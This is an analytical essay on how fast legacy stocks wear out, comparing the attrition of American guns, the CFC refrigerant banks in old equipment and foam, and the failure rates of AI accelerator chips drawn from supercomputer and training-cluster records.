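Guns wear out, but a well-maintained one can last a century or more, according to The Trace (2023), a news site about gun violence. A neglected gun rusts, and parts break. Owners lose guns, thieves steal them, police seize and destroy them, and smugglers take them abroad. Several of these events only move a gun to someone else. A pistol smuggled out of the United States has left the American stock but still works, like exported machinery that national statistics count as retired.

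Theft can make a gun more dangerous by moving it from a household to a criminal. The Trace (2021) estimates from FBI data that private owners reported about 300,000 stolen guns in 2020, and a survey of owners suggested about 380,000 a year. Most of these guns probably stay in use. Cook and Ludwig (1997), in *Guns in America*, cite an earlier survey of prisoners in which 32 per cent had stolen their most recently acquired handgun.

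Destroying a gun removes it permanently, but few guns are destroyed. New York's police destroy about 6,500 a year, and Chicago's destroyed 3,100 in 2019 and 2020 combined. Twelve American states have laws that encourage or require the police to sell seized guns instead. Kentucky's state police hold auctions several times a year, and a newspaper found that criminals later used nearly three dozen of the guns sold. Buybacks, in which a city pays owners to hand in guns, collect even fewer. The Trace cites a study that found 339 buybacks between 1991 and 2015, which collected just over 16,000 guns in total, or about 47 each.

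### Estimates of the attrition rate

The best-known estimate of gun attrition, 1 per cent a year, began as an assumption. Philip Cook, an economist at Duke University, needed a rate in the early 1990s to estimate how many of the guns ever made still existed. He told The Trace that he "struggled" with the number. He knew it was above zero and thought 5 per cent was unlikely, so he used 1 per cent as a "what if". The result agreed with what gun owners reported in his survey, which gives the assumption some support.

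The Trace tried to add up the losses in 2021 and guessed that fewer than 500,000 guns leave circulation each year, or about 0.13 per cent of an estimated 393 million. The site said it had no reliable figure for guns that break. The Truth About Guns, a website for gun enthusiasts, added up its own guesses for wear, rust, loss, export and surrender, then subtracted homemade guns from the total to get a net loss of 0.051 per cent a year. It also tried ten times that rate as an extreme case.

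If guns left circulation at Cook's rate of 1 per cent a year, 74 per cent (0.99^30) of them would remain after 30 years. At 5 per cent a year, which he thought unlikely, 21 per cent (0.95^30) would remain.

| Source of the rate | Loss per year | Still in circulation after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| The Truth About Guns, sum of guesses | 0.051% | 98% |
| The Trace, upper limit of its guess | 0.13% | 96% |
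| The Truth About Guns, extreme case | 0.51% | 86% |
| Cook, working assumption | 1% | 74% |
| Cook, rate he thought unlikely | 5% | 21% |

Surveys can be used to check these rates, but their results differ. The Trace counts more than 465 million guns made for or imported into the American market since 1899. At Cook's rate, applied from 1946, about 352 million of them would remain. Berrigan, Azrael and Miller (2022), in *The Number and Type of Private Firearms in the United States*, estimate from the 2019 National Firearms Survey that American adults owned 326 million. That suggests an attrition rate of about 1 per cent or slightly more. English (2024), in *2021 National Firearms Survey*, a separate study with a similar name, estimates more than 415 million, which would mean that fewer than half as many guns had disappeared as Cook's rate implies. Officials defending a state's gun law have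 asked a federal court not to consider English's survey.

Both comparisons assume that people tell interviewers about all their guns. If some do not, the unreported guns are counted as attrition and the estimated rate is too high. Repeated surveys cannot measure the loss directly either, because it is smaller than their margin of error. The 2015 estimate was 265 million guns, plus or minus about 20 million, while an annual attrition rate of 1 per cent would have removed only about 12 million by the next survey in 2019.

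Cook's rate may also be out of date. Deborah Azrael, who has worked on several of the national surveys, told The Trace that it was an open question whether to lower the rate for the years since sales surged. New guns have had less time to rust, and many belong to people who seldom fire them. Berrigan and colleagues found that the half of owners with more than two guns held 87 per cent of the stock. An owner can't fire each of ten guns as often as a single gun, so the guns in large collections probably wear slowly.

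The disagreement is large in percentage terms, but it would make little difference to a regulator, because either rate would leave far more than enough guns to supply every criminal in the country. Of the 326 million guns in 2019, 241 million would remain after 30 years if 1 per cent were lost each year, and 314 million if 0.13 per cent were.

Evidence for the rest of the world is poorer. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that civilians held about 857 million guns worldwide, 393 million of them in the United States. That estimate covers only one point in time. The Small Arms Survey (2007) warned that most countries had too few repeated counts to show how civilian holdings were changing, so there is no comparable attrition rate for the world as a whole.

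### The age of guns, and of guns used in crime

According to Cook and Ludwig, the average gun in circulation in 1994 had been with its owner for 13 years. The guns themselves were older, because many had previous owners. About a third of the handguns that people had acquired in the two years before the survey were second-hand. Of the handguns acquired in 1993 or 1994, 38 per cent held ten or more rounds, compared with 14 per cent of those acquired earlier. Buyers may have found the older models dated, but those guns still worked well enough to be used in robberies.

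Guns that police recover after crimes may be much newer than the stock as a whole. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) traces many of them and calculates a "time-to-crime", the period from a gun's first retail sale to its recovery. In 2020 police recovered almost twice as many guns within a year of purchase as in 2019, according to The Trace's reporting on ATF data. This increase does not by itself show that old guns are becoming less important to crime.

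Trace data cannot support that conclusion on their own. Suppose police recover 100 guns sold 20 years ago and 100 sold last year. The average time-to-crime is ten and a half years. If the number of recent guns doubles and the number of old ones stays the same, the average falls to just over seven years, although criminals are using as many old guns as before. A similar effect probably explains part of the change in 2020, when the number of new guns reaching the American market rose by 62 per cent.

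The sample is also selective, because it contains only guns that police found and submitted for tracing. Old guns are harder to trace because the sales records may no longer exist. A trace normally ends at the first retail buyer. Cook and Ludwig estimated that about 2 million guns a year changed hands without a licensed dealer, and a trace can't establish when such a gun reached the person who used it in a crime. Calculating attrition would also require knowing how many guns have broken or vanished, which traces don't record.

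The guns that criminals use may still disappear faster than the rest, since police are more likely to seize them. Chicago's police alone recover as many as 11,000 guns in a year. If criminals' guns do disappear faster, a single attrition rate averages over a small stock that turns over quickly in criminal hands and a very large one that lasts for decades in cupboards and safes. Theft and informal sales can keep moving guns from the large stock to the small one, so fast turnover among criminals would not soon exhaust the supply.

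### Ammunition and spare parts

An old gun is useless without cartridges that fit it. Owners of guns in rare calibres may have to pay high prices or load their own ammunition, but supply hardly limits guns in common calibres as long as new guns use the same cartridges. Factories still make huge quantities of the .22 Long Rifle cartridge, which dates from the 1880s, and the standard 9-millimetre pistol cartridge, which dates from the early 1900s, for use in new guns.

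A steady supply of ammunition matters more to armies than to criminals. An army fires so many rounds that its rifles soon become useless without resupply. A murderer may need only one cartridge, and a robber may never fire at all. Cartridges also last for decades if kept dry, so a shortage would take a long time to affect someone who needs only a few.

Springs and firing pins wear out, but replacements for popular models are cheap and easy to find, and owners can also take them from broken guns of the same type. American federal law treats the frame or receiver, which holds the mechanism together, as the firearm, so an owner can replace nearly everything else and legally still have the same gun. Repair is an obstacle mainly for unusual models, for which a new part can cost more than the gun is worth.

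By controlling the supply of ammunition, as with tritium, a government could affect items that it had exempted from its other rules. Tritium for American warheads comes from the reactors of a single power company and has a half-life of 12.3 years. But cartridges come from many factories and from hobbyists who refill used cases at home, and they keep far better. A government that restricted ammunition would therefore have to deal with a second legacy stock, the cartridges that people already own.

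## Refrigeration equipment and the refrigerant inside it

A refrigerator moves heat by circulating a fluid, the refrigerant, which evaporates inside the cabinet and condenses outside it. Cooling doesn't use up the refrigerant, so a well-sealed machine can run for its whole life on what was added at the factory. For decades the usual refrigerants were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers also used to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. When CFCs escape, they drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone. They are also powerful greenhouse gases.

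This kind of equipment therefore has two lifetimes, that of the machine, which ends when it breaks or its owner replaces it, and that of the CFC inside, which ends when it leaks out or somebody destroys it. Crushing a gun or AI chip prevents it from doing further harm, but crushing a refrigerator may cause most of the harm it ever does, by releasing the CFC.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted the production of CFCs but let owners keep their old machines. According to Inside Climate News' *Long Phased-Out Refrigeration and Insulation Chemicals Still Widely in Use*, developed countries had stopped making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005), a joint report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and the treaty's technical panel, TEAP, calls the gas in existing equipment,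 foams and stockpiles that has not yet reached the air a "bank". According to the report, neither the Montreal Protocol nor the climate treaties require anyone to stop CFCs escaping from this bank.

### How long machines last and how fast they leak

The figures for refrigerators and shops come mainly from the 2005 report's chapter *Refrigeration* (Devotta, Sicars and colleagues, 2005). Those for air conditioners and chillers come mainly from its chapter *Residential and Commercial Air Conditioning and Heating* (Peixoto, Butrymowicz and colleagues, 2005). A chiller is a large machine that cools water to air-condition a whole building.

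| Equipment | Working life | Refrigerant lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Household refrigerator | About 20 years | About 1% in newer models |
| Small building air conditioner | 12 to 15 years | 2 to 5% |
| Supermarket and other shop systems | About 10 years | 30% worldwide, 18% in a survey of supermarkets |
| Large chiller | 25 to 30 years | 4% or more in old CFC models, 0.5% in the best new ones |

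Only the refrigerator's 20 years is an estimate of how long the average unit lasts. Engineers assumed the other lifetimes to calculate costs or climate effects, so those figures are less precise than they look. Leak rates also vary widely within each type of equipment. The 1,700 supermarket systems in the survey, all in the United States and Europe, lost between 3 and 22 per cent of their refrigerant a year. Devotta and colleagues attribute the higher worldwide figure to less care over leaks and disposal elsewhere.

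Car air conditioners last about as long as the car, and they leak quickly because they have flexible hoses and vibrate constantly. According to the IPCC's *Mobile Air Conditioning*, manufacturers stopped using CFCs in nearly all new units in 1993 or 1994. Older cars still held a large bank of CFCs in 2002. The next table compares it with other CFC banks, using the IPCC's estimates for cooling equipment and its chapter on foam. Its emissions figures include losses during repairs and at disposal.

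| CFCs, thousands of tonnes | Bank in 2002 | Emitted in 2002 | Share of bank emitted | Bank projected for 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car air conditioners | 149 | 60 | 40% | 13 |
| Shop refrigeration | 187 | 55 | 29% | 6 |
| Building air conditioning | 84 | 13 | 15% | 27 |
| Household refrigerators | 107 | 8 | 7% | 37 |
| Insulating foams | 1,860 | 16 | 0.9% | 1,305 |

In 2002 foams held about 77 per cent of the CFCs in foams and cooling equipment combined. That share was projected to reach 93 per cent by 2015, because the cooling equipment leaked faster and would empty first. The average leak rate in 2002 was therefore a poor guide to leakage in later years, as it is for any stock that mixes short-lived and durable items.

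Even the 2002 emission rate for foams can't be extrapolated. At that rate, the foams would have taken more than a century to empty, but in the projection their bank shrinks by an average of about 43,000 tonnes a year, nearly three times the 2002 emissions. Foam holds its gas well while in place, and the report expected most of the release to come when people scrap the appliance or demolish the building that contains it.

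### The bank calculation

The size of a bank follows from simple bookkeeping:

this year's bank = last year's bank + new filling − leakage − destruction

New filling includes the charge in new machines and top-ups for old ones. Refrigerant that a technician moves from one machine to another stays in the bank.

Suppose a country's equipment holds 1,000 tonnes of CFC. Each year, 10 per cent of the CFC held at the start of the year leaks, and a government programme destroys another 20 tonnes. Factories supply 80 tonnes a year for two years, then a ban stops production.

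| Year | Bank at start | New filling | Leakage | Destruction | Bank at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 960 |
| 2 | 960 | 80 | 96 | 20 | 924 |
| 3 | 924 | 0 | 92 | 20 | 812 |

Production falls to zero in the third year, yet emissions fall by only 4 tonnes. The bank shrinks by 112 tonnes, but 92 of those tonnes leak into the air. Faster attrition reduces the total harm from most legacy stocks, but with a refrigerant bank the harm comes from attrition through leakage. Unless the CFC is destroyed, all of it eventually escapes, and a lower leak rate only delays this.

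### Estimating the bank from the atmosphere

Researchers estimate banks indirectly because they can't inspect every refrigerator and insulated wall, and for years their two main methods disagreed. A bottom-up estimate starts from sales of each kind of equipment and applies typical leak rates. A top-down estimate takes all the CFC ever produced and subtracts the amount emitted, which researchers infer from the concentration in the air. The 2005 report's bottom-up estimates were much larger than the top-down estimates in the official ozone assessments of the time.

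The top-down method is sensitive to small errors because it subtracts one large number from another of similar size. If factories made 100 units and 90 have escaped, the bank is 10. If they really made 105, the bank is 15, which is 50 per cent larger. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues found this sensitivity in the data for CFC-11, the main gas in foams, in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (2020). Raising the production figures by 5 per cent made the estimated 2011 bank about 50 per cent larger, and raising them by 10 per cent doubled it.

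The result also depends on how long the gas survives in the atmosphere. If sunlight breaks it down quickly, factories and equipment must have released more to maintain the measured concentration, which leaves less in the bank. With an average atmospheric lifetime of 45 years, which the official assessment used in 2003, the top-down calculation gives an empty CFC-11 bank by 2010. With a newer estimate that averages 63 years, it gives about a million tonnes remaining.

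Lickley and colleagues combined the two methods in a Bayesian model, one that starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the ranges to fit observations. The starting ranges came from bottom-up sources: industry and UN records of production, the division of that production among different products, and published release rates for each product. The model then calculated the bank year by year with an equation much like the one above:

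Bank(t) = (1 − DE) × Production(t) + (1 − RF) × Bank(t − 1)

DE is the fraction of new production that escapes almost at once, for example from spray cans. RF is the fraction of the existing bank that escapes during the year. Both can change from year to year. The year's emissions are DE times new production plus RF times the bank. The researchers compared these emissions with those they had inferred from measured concentrations and atmospheric lifetimes. In the final estimate, they gave more weight to combinations of production, DE and RF that produced a close match.

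The resulting bank estimates for CFC-11 and for CFC-12, the main CFC in cooling equipment, were somewhat higher than the earlier bottom-up estimates and far higher than the old top-down ones. This was partly because of the longer atmospheric lifetime and partly because countries had apparently under-reported production. The model's estimate of total CFC-11 production from 1955 to 2016 was about 13 per cent higher than the figures in earlier assessments. Lickley and colleagues also found that a substantial bank of CFC-12 probably remained, although the official 2018 assessment had concluded that it was exhausted.

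In their projections, CFC-12 escapes sooner than CFC-11. Of the CFC-12 expected to escape between 2000 and 2100 without intervention, 86 per cent had escaped by 2020. For CFC-11 the figure was 48 per cent, which left about 1.3 million tonnes still to escape, mostly from foams. Measured by warming over a century, future releases of all the CFCs they studied were equivalent to 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and releases since 2000 to 25 billion.

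They also calculated when ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica would fall back to their 1980 level. If the banks stayed in place, this would happen in 2080. Destroying every bank in 2020 would have brought the date forward to 2074, and doing so in 2000 would have brought it forward to 2067. Total destruction was never realistic, so these dates show the most that a programme could have gained. Waiting from 2000 to 2020 eliminated more than half of that possible gain.

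The model cannot determine the size of the bank from air samples alone. Once production stops, the samples show only the bank's emissions, which equal the bank multiplied by its release rate. A million tonnes leaking at 5 per cent a year and two million leaking at 2.5 per cent both emit 50,000 tonnes a year. To tell them apart, researchers still need the product-by-product release rates used in the bottom-up inventories. The model also left out stockpiles, for lack of data. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, addressed another weakness by estimating the atmospheric lifetimes together with the banks instead of fixing the lifetimes beforehand.

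Knowing the size of the bank also helps catch cheating. Emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, when the bank should have been the only large source left. The 2020 study found that banks could explain the emissions up to 2012 but not the increase, which supported other researchers' suspicion that someone was making CFC-11 illegally. Without a good estimate of the bank, the increase could plausibly have been blamed on old foam. The illegal production also enlarged the legacy stock. Assuming that only about a fifth of the gas escaped at once, the researchers estimated that the rest had added about 140,000 tonnes to the bank.

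*Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) later applied the method to more gases and again found large banks in old equipment. CFC-11, CFC-12 and halons (fire-fighting gases) dominated these banks when the study weighted each gas by the damage it does to ozone.

Manufacturers adopted the HCFCs in that study as less harmful substitutes for CFCs, but governments later decided to phase them out too. Equipment that complied with the CFC phase-out therefore became legacy stock under the HCFC phase-out. Cooling equipment held 1.5 million tonnes of HCFCs in 2002, nearly three times the amount of CFCs it held, and the IPCC expected the HCFC total to reach 1.8 million tonnes by 2015.

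### Why old machines need a supply of refrigerant

A leaking machine needs topping up, so its life can depend on whether its owner can still buy the right refrigerant. Without top-ups, a supermarket system that leaks 18 per cent a year would hold 55 per cent of its charge after three years, and would probably stop cooling properly before then.

The dependence is much weaker for a machine that leaks little. According to Peixoto and colleagues, the United States had nearly 37,000 chillers that used CFC-11, with an average charge of about 390 kilograms. Such a chiller needs about 16 kilograms a year if it leaks 4 per cent of its charge annually, but only about 2 if its owner can reduce the rate to 0.5 per cent. A store of 100 kilograms would last about six years at the higher rate and about fifty at the lower, which is longer than the chiller is likely to last. Over the three decades before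 the 2005 report, better design and maintenance had cut the refrigerant a chiller needs over its life more than tenfold. This prevented a lot of emissions, but it also helped owners keep old machines after production ended.

Long-lived equipment sustains demand for refrigerant. When Devotta and colleagues wrote, about half of the world's 1.5 billion household refrigerators still used CFC-12, although factories in developed countries had finished switching to other refrigerants. They reported that this continued use had significantly slowed the fall in demand for CFC-12 for repairs. *Recovery and Destruction of ODS Banks*, a paper by the environmental campaign group EIA, cited an estimate that once production ended in 2010, the world would still need up to 30,000 tonnes of CFCs to service old equipment, falling later to 3,000.

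Part of that supply could come from scrapped machines. The IPCC put the price of recovery equipment at from about $500 upwards, and noted that a workshop could offset the cost by buying less new refrigerant. Recovery prevents an immediate release, but if the workshop resells the CFC, the gas keeps other old machines running, much as tritium from dismantled American warheads supplied the remaining ones. The gas can still leak from those machines later.

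### Retrofitting, early replacement and disposal

An owner who can't get CFCs, or expects them to become expensive, can convert the machine to another refrigerant. Peixoto and colleagues report that navies converted a number of ship and submarine chillers from CFC-114 to a chlorine-free substitute. Conversion is not always easy, since a compressor suits a particular range of pressures and some substitutes need a different lubricating oil. In several countries, mechanics refilled car air conditioners with flammable hydrocarbons, against the manufacturers' advice and often illegally.

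A retrofit lets the machine work for many more years without CFCs. The technician may destroy, resell or release the CFC that was inside. In 2005, releasing it deliberately was still legal in many countries.

Early replacement has the same limitation. Replacing an average American CFC-11 chiller ten years early prevents about 160 kilograms of emissions over that decade, at a leak rate of 4 per cent a year. The chiller still contains 390 kilograms when it is switched off, so careful disposal prevents more than twice as much. If the scrapyard cuts the pipes, the 390 kilograms escape ten years sooner than they otherwise would.

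Replacement can still be worthwhile for other reasons. The best new chillers and air conditioners used up to a third less energy than the average one in service, so an owner might replace an old machine to save on electricity. IPCC (2007) called for more emphasis on replacing CFC chillers, because the gas has a strong warming effect and the older designs are leaky. But replacement can be slow. Factories stopped making CFC chillers in 1993, yet about half of the large centrifugal chillers in use still ran on CFCs when the 2005 report came out.

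Disposal is hardest to control when each item contains very little refrigerant. Household refrigerators last about 20 years, so about 5 per cent of them reach the end of their lives each year. At the time of the 2005 report, that was 75 million units a year, each containing about 100 grams of refrigerant, or 7,500 tonnes in total. If the refrigerant is CFC-12, 100 grams warms the climate about as much over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide. But 100 grams is worth too little to pay for a technician's time, so governments have had to use incentives or penalties to get people to recover it.

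Gas is even harder to recover from foam, because it is spread through millions of tiny bubbles. Some companies already extract it from old refrigerators, at a cost of $10 to $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. In 2005 there was little experience of doing this with buildings. Removing the foam early would also mean losing insulation that saves energy, and Lickley and colleagues warn that this loss must be weighed against the warming effect of the gas.

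The IPCC expected large quantities of building foam to come out of use between 2030 and 2050, 34 to 54 years after developed countries stopped making CFCs. A regulator who relied on the 20-year life of a refrigerator would have expected the CFC problem in those countries to be largely over by about 2016. Whether the gas in the foam escapes will depend on how demolition crews handle the foam, and few of those workers will have been working when the ban began.

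## How often AI accelerators physically fail

AI chips fail when their electronic parts break, whereas tritium decays and old chillers leak. Estimates of how often chips fail range from well under 1 per cent a year to 30 per cent. After ten years, nearly all of today's chips would still work at the lowest rate, but only about 5 per cent would at the highest. Much of the gap arises because people count different events as failures.

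### Errors, interruptions and replacements

An accelerator consists of a processor and its memory, mounted on a circuit board that plugs into a server. The memory stores data as bits, each a one or a zero. Radiation, leaking electrical charge or a manufacturing defect can flip a bit. The chip automatically corrects a single flipped bit. If two bits flip in the same small block of data (a double-bit error), the chip can detect the error but not correct it, and the program using that data normally crashes.

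Recent chips can work around damaged memory. Nvidia's A100 and H100 can each replace up to 512 faulty rows of memory cells with spare ones. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes memory faults and other failures. For example, a GPU can "fall off the bus", meaning its server can no longer reach it. The usual reason is a loose connection or a contact that has failed after repeated heating and cooling. A small part on the circuit board can also fail while the processor still works.

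Most errors do not end a chip's life. In November 2024 a double-bit error on an H100 at the University of Illinois crashed a job that had been running for almost a day. The server was out of use for another 19 hours before it accepted jobs again. An engineer could count this as an error, a job interruption or 19 hours of downtime, but nobody had to replace the GPU. Only permanent losses shrink a legacy stock, and even a discarded card may work again if someone repairs it.

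### Titan's faulty cards

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that the laboratory had expected about one failure a day but saw only about one a week in the early years. The rate began to rise in July 2015. Double-bit errors crashed 58 jobs in all of 2015 and 47 in the first two months of 2016. At the peak, after three and a half years in service, Titan was losing an average of 12 GPUs a day.

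By late 2016 investigators had found a manufacturing fault on the card, outside the GPU chip. Technicians could not easily repair the faulty component, so they had to replace whole cards. Heat contributed most to the failures, and GPUs at the top of a rack failed sooner and more often than those lower down.

Nvidia no longer made the K20X, and its failure models had not predicted so many failures, so there were too few spares. Oak Ridge used an Nvidia model to choose which cards to replace first, based on their age, location and exposure to heat. Suppliers eventually found or made enough cards to replace 9,500 by July 2017. A regulator would have to decide how to treat such spares. If a manufacturer restarts production of an old design, the new cards are non-compliant items made after the control date, but without them the legacy stock shrinks faster.

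The other 9,188 GPUs stayed in service. In a simplified calculation, Zimmer and colleagues assumed that five of these older GPUs and one of the 9,500 replacements failed each day. A job that used 4,000 older GPUs would then crash every 11 hours on average, and one that used 4,000 replacements every 57 hours. Oak Ridge changed its scheduling software to give large jobs priority on the newer GPUs. The largest jobs' share of crashes from double-bit errors fell from about 55 per cent to 32 per cent by early 2018.

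Unreliable chips are a much smaller problem for someone who needs only a few. At the failure rate assumed for the older GPUs, a job using eight of them would crash about once every 230 days.

### How long Titan's GPUs survived

In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) analysed 19,319 GPUs installed in Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer before 2016. They counted a GPU as failed when it first had a recorded double-bit error or lost its connection to the host computer, because both were typical signs of failing resistors on Titan's GPU cards. By that measure, 4,220 GPUs (22 per cent) failed. The other 15,099 had no recorded failure before they left service.

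Statisticians call those 15,099 lifetimes censored, because the records show only that each GPU lasted at least as long as its time in service. Dividing failures by the original number of GPUs would overstate survival, since a GPU removed after three years had no chance to fail in its fourth. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, divides the failures at each age by the number of GPUs still in service at that age:

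S(t) = (1 − f₁/n₁) × (1 − f₂/n₂) × …

where n is the number still in service just before each age at which failures occur, f is the number that fail then, and the multiplication stops at age t. Suppose 2 of 100 GPUs fail in the first year and the owner then removes 48 working ones. If 5 of the remaining 50 fail in the second year, estimated survival is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88 per cent. Simply counting 7 failures among 100 GPUs would give 93 per cent.

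Researchers at Oak Ridge applied this method to Titan and found that a GPU's survival depended heavily on its position. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom. In the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads from their chart that more than 95 per cent of GPUs in the bottom cage survived for three years, and that six-year survival was above 90 per cent in the best positions and above 60 per cent in the worst. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same GPUs, also shows lower survival in the top cage than in the bottom one, both for double-bit errors and for GPUs that lost their connection to the host computer ("fell off the bus").

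Heat may not explain the whole pattern. Min and colleagues found that failures followed the cabinets' order in the network more closely than their positions on the floor. The scheduling software used that network to assign jobs and gave some GPUs far more work than others, so heavy use may also have contributed. Failures were most common at around three and a half years of age. A second, later cluster of double-bit errors may have had a separate cause.

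### Whether Titan supports a 30 per cent depreciation rate

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE*, uses a 30 per cent annual depreciation rate that is meant to cover both breakdown and obsolescence, but the model's appendix derives the rate from breakdown alone. The appendix gives 2.8 years as the average time before a Titan GPU failed, divides one by 2.8 to get about 0.36, and treats that as roughly 0.3 a year.

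Titan's records do not support a failure rate that high. At 30 per cent a year, a machine with 18,688 GPUs would lose about 15 a day throughout its life, which is more than Titan lost at the worst point of its crisis. Titan's original GPUs ran for very roughly 95,000 years in total, counting about four years for each one that Oak Ridge replaced and about six for each of the rest. They had 4,220 first failures, or about 4.4 per cent a year.

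This may be too low, because Oak Ridge removed many of the GPUs most likely to fail before they failed. At the other extreme, if all 9,500 replaced GPUs are counted as failures, including those that still worked, about half of the original stock was lost in a little over four years, equivalent to a constant rate of about 17 per cent a year. That is still well below 30 per cent, even though the machine had a serious manufacturing fault.

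The 2.8-year figure may be an average of only the GPUs that failed, or it may include the time in service of GPUs that were still working when they were removed. If 10 light bulbs out of 100 fail at an average age of three years and the other 90 still work after six, the average bulb lasts much longer than three years. The appendix also states that GPUs installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years, which is impossible because Titan closed in the summer of 2019. A rate of 30 per cent may still be reasonable for the loss of economic value, but Titan's failures are not evidence for it.

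### Delta and Summit

Cui and colleagues studied newer chips in Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. They had records for 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Workloads were moderate, with average utilisation of 51 per cent for the A100s and 41 per cent for the H100s, and liquid cooling kept the GPUs' average temperatures low, at 40°C or below.

| | A100 | H100 |
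|---|---|---|
| Critical errors logged | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Average time between critical errors, whole system | 1.4 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Memory errors the chip could not correct | 34 | 24 |
| Average time between such memory errors, per GPU | 32 years | 10 years |
| Failed attempts to substitute a spare memory row | 0 | 8 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |

The two groups together had about 2,800 critical errors for every replacement. Most were memory-management errors, which faulty user programs can cause even when the hardware is sound. The four A100s that technicians replaced had failed to start, and the two H100s had memory errors that the chips could neither correct nor repair by substituting spare rows.

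The A100s provided about 1,100 GPU-years of service, so the replacement rate was 0.36 per cent a year. The H100s provided 243 GPU-years, for a rate of 0.8 per cent. With so few replacements, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent for the A100s and 0.1 to 3 per cent for the H100s.

The difference in memory errors is better supported. An H100 on Delta has 2.4 times as much memory as an A100 but the same limit of 512 row substitutions. Cui and colleagues attribute the higher error rate mainly to the extra memory, and suspect that a lower signalling voltage and more memory stacks, which make cooling harder, also contribute. No H100 fell off the bus during the study, whereas the A100s had ten such errors. Delta's H100s are built into modules with their main processors, which leaves fewer connections to fail. H100s sold as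 separate cards may behave differently.

Summit, the successor to Titan at Oak Ridge, had 27,756 Nvidia V100 GPUs. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (2024), Oles, Schmedding and colleagues examined Summit's error logs from January 2020 to May 2022 and found 295 double-bit errors on 112 GPUs, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Thirty-three GPUs had more than one such error, often within hours of each other, and Oak Ridge decommissioned 11 of the 33. That count excludes any GPUs retired for other kinds of fault.

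The monthly count of double-bit errors on Summit did not rise over the period. The period ended almost four years after Summit first appeared in the world ranking of supercomputers, so many of its GPUs were probably older by then than Titan's were when its failures peaked. Memory errors on Summit were linked to large swings in power consumption and heavy long-term use. High temperatures made no significant difference, unlike on Titan.

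A few bad chips seem to cause a large share of failures elsewhere too. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, studied a commercial cluster with thousands of GPUs. They could not predict when a GPU would fail, but when they ranked the servers by risk, the riskiest 5 per cent accounted for 64 per cent of later failures. By that measure, a server in that group was about 34 times as likely to fail as one outside it. An owner could therefore make an old stock much more reliable by removing a small number of servers.

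### The 9 per cent failure rate

A widely quoted estimate that 9 per cent of AI chips fail each year comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Shilov's Tom's Hardware article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports that Meta used 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. GPU faults, including faults in the links between GPUs, caused 148 of them, and memory faults caused another 72. These 220 interruptions equal 1.3 per cent of the number of GPUs, or 9 per cent when scaled from 54 days to a year.

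The arithmetic is correct, but it counts interruptions rather than replaced GPUs. Thousands of GPUs worked on the same calculation, so a fault in one could stop them all, even if that GPU worked again after a restart. The article does not include the number of GPUs Meta replaced. On Delta, technicians replaced two H100s after 24 uncorrectable memory errors, or one for every twelve errors. If the same proportion applied to Meta's interruptions, Meta would have replaced about 18 GPUs, equivalent to 0.8 per cent a year. This is a guess based on only two replacements, but it shows that the replacement rate could be far lower than the interruption rate.

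The same article extrapolates to a failure rate of about 27 per cent over three years, but notes that GPUs probably fail more often after their first year. A 54-day run is too short to show whether they do.

### The three-year lifespan

The claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years has even weaker support. It comes from an unnamed person described as a principal architect for generative AI at Alphabet, Google's parent company. An anonymous technology investor posted the remark online, and Shilov reported it but acknowledged that he could not verify who had made it. According to the architect, a GPU in use 60 to 70 per cent of the time would typically survive one or two years, and three at most.

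Goedecke thinks the remark probably came from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions, which rewards them for sounding sure of themselves. He bases this on similar screenshots the investor had posted. The quoted words were "I think the lifespan will be three years at most", and he points out that an architect who knew Google's actual failure rate could have given it instead.

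Delta's A100s provide a direct test of the architect's estimate. If GPUs failed at a constant rate and lasted three years on average, longer than the architect estimated, about 250 of the 448 would have failed within 895 days, but technicians replaced only four. Delta's GPUs were somewhat less busy than the ones the architect described, but that probably doesn't explain a sixtyfold difference.

Some much older chips are reportedly still in use. According to Goedecke, Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. These statements show that chips can last a long time, but not what share of the original chips survived, because a company can keep a type of server in service for years while replacing individual GPUs inside it. The architect may also have meant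 how long a company would choose to keep a GPU, which depends on what the GPU earns.

### What young chips cannot show about wear-out

The next table shows what would remain of a legacy stock after ten years if each of these rates were a constant attrition rate.

| Source of the rate | Event counted | Rate per year | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | Replacement | 0.36% | 96% |
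| Delta, H100 | Replacement | 0.8% | 92% |
| Titan, original GPUs | First recorded failure | 4.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3 training, H100 | Interruption | 9% | 41% |
| Titan, to July 2017 | Replacement, including working GPUs | 17% | 18% |
| *GATE* | Assumed depreciation | 30% | 5% |

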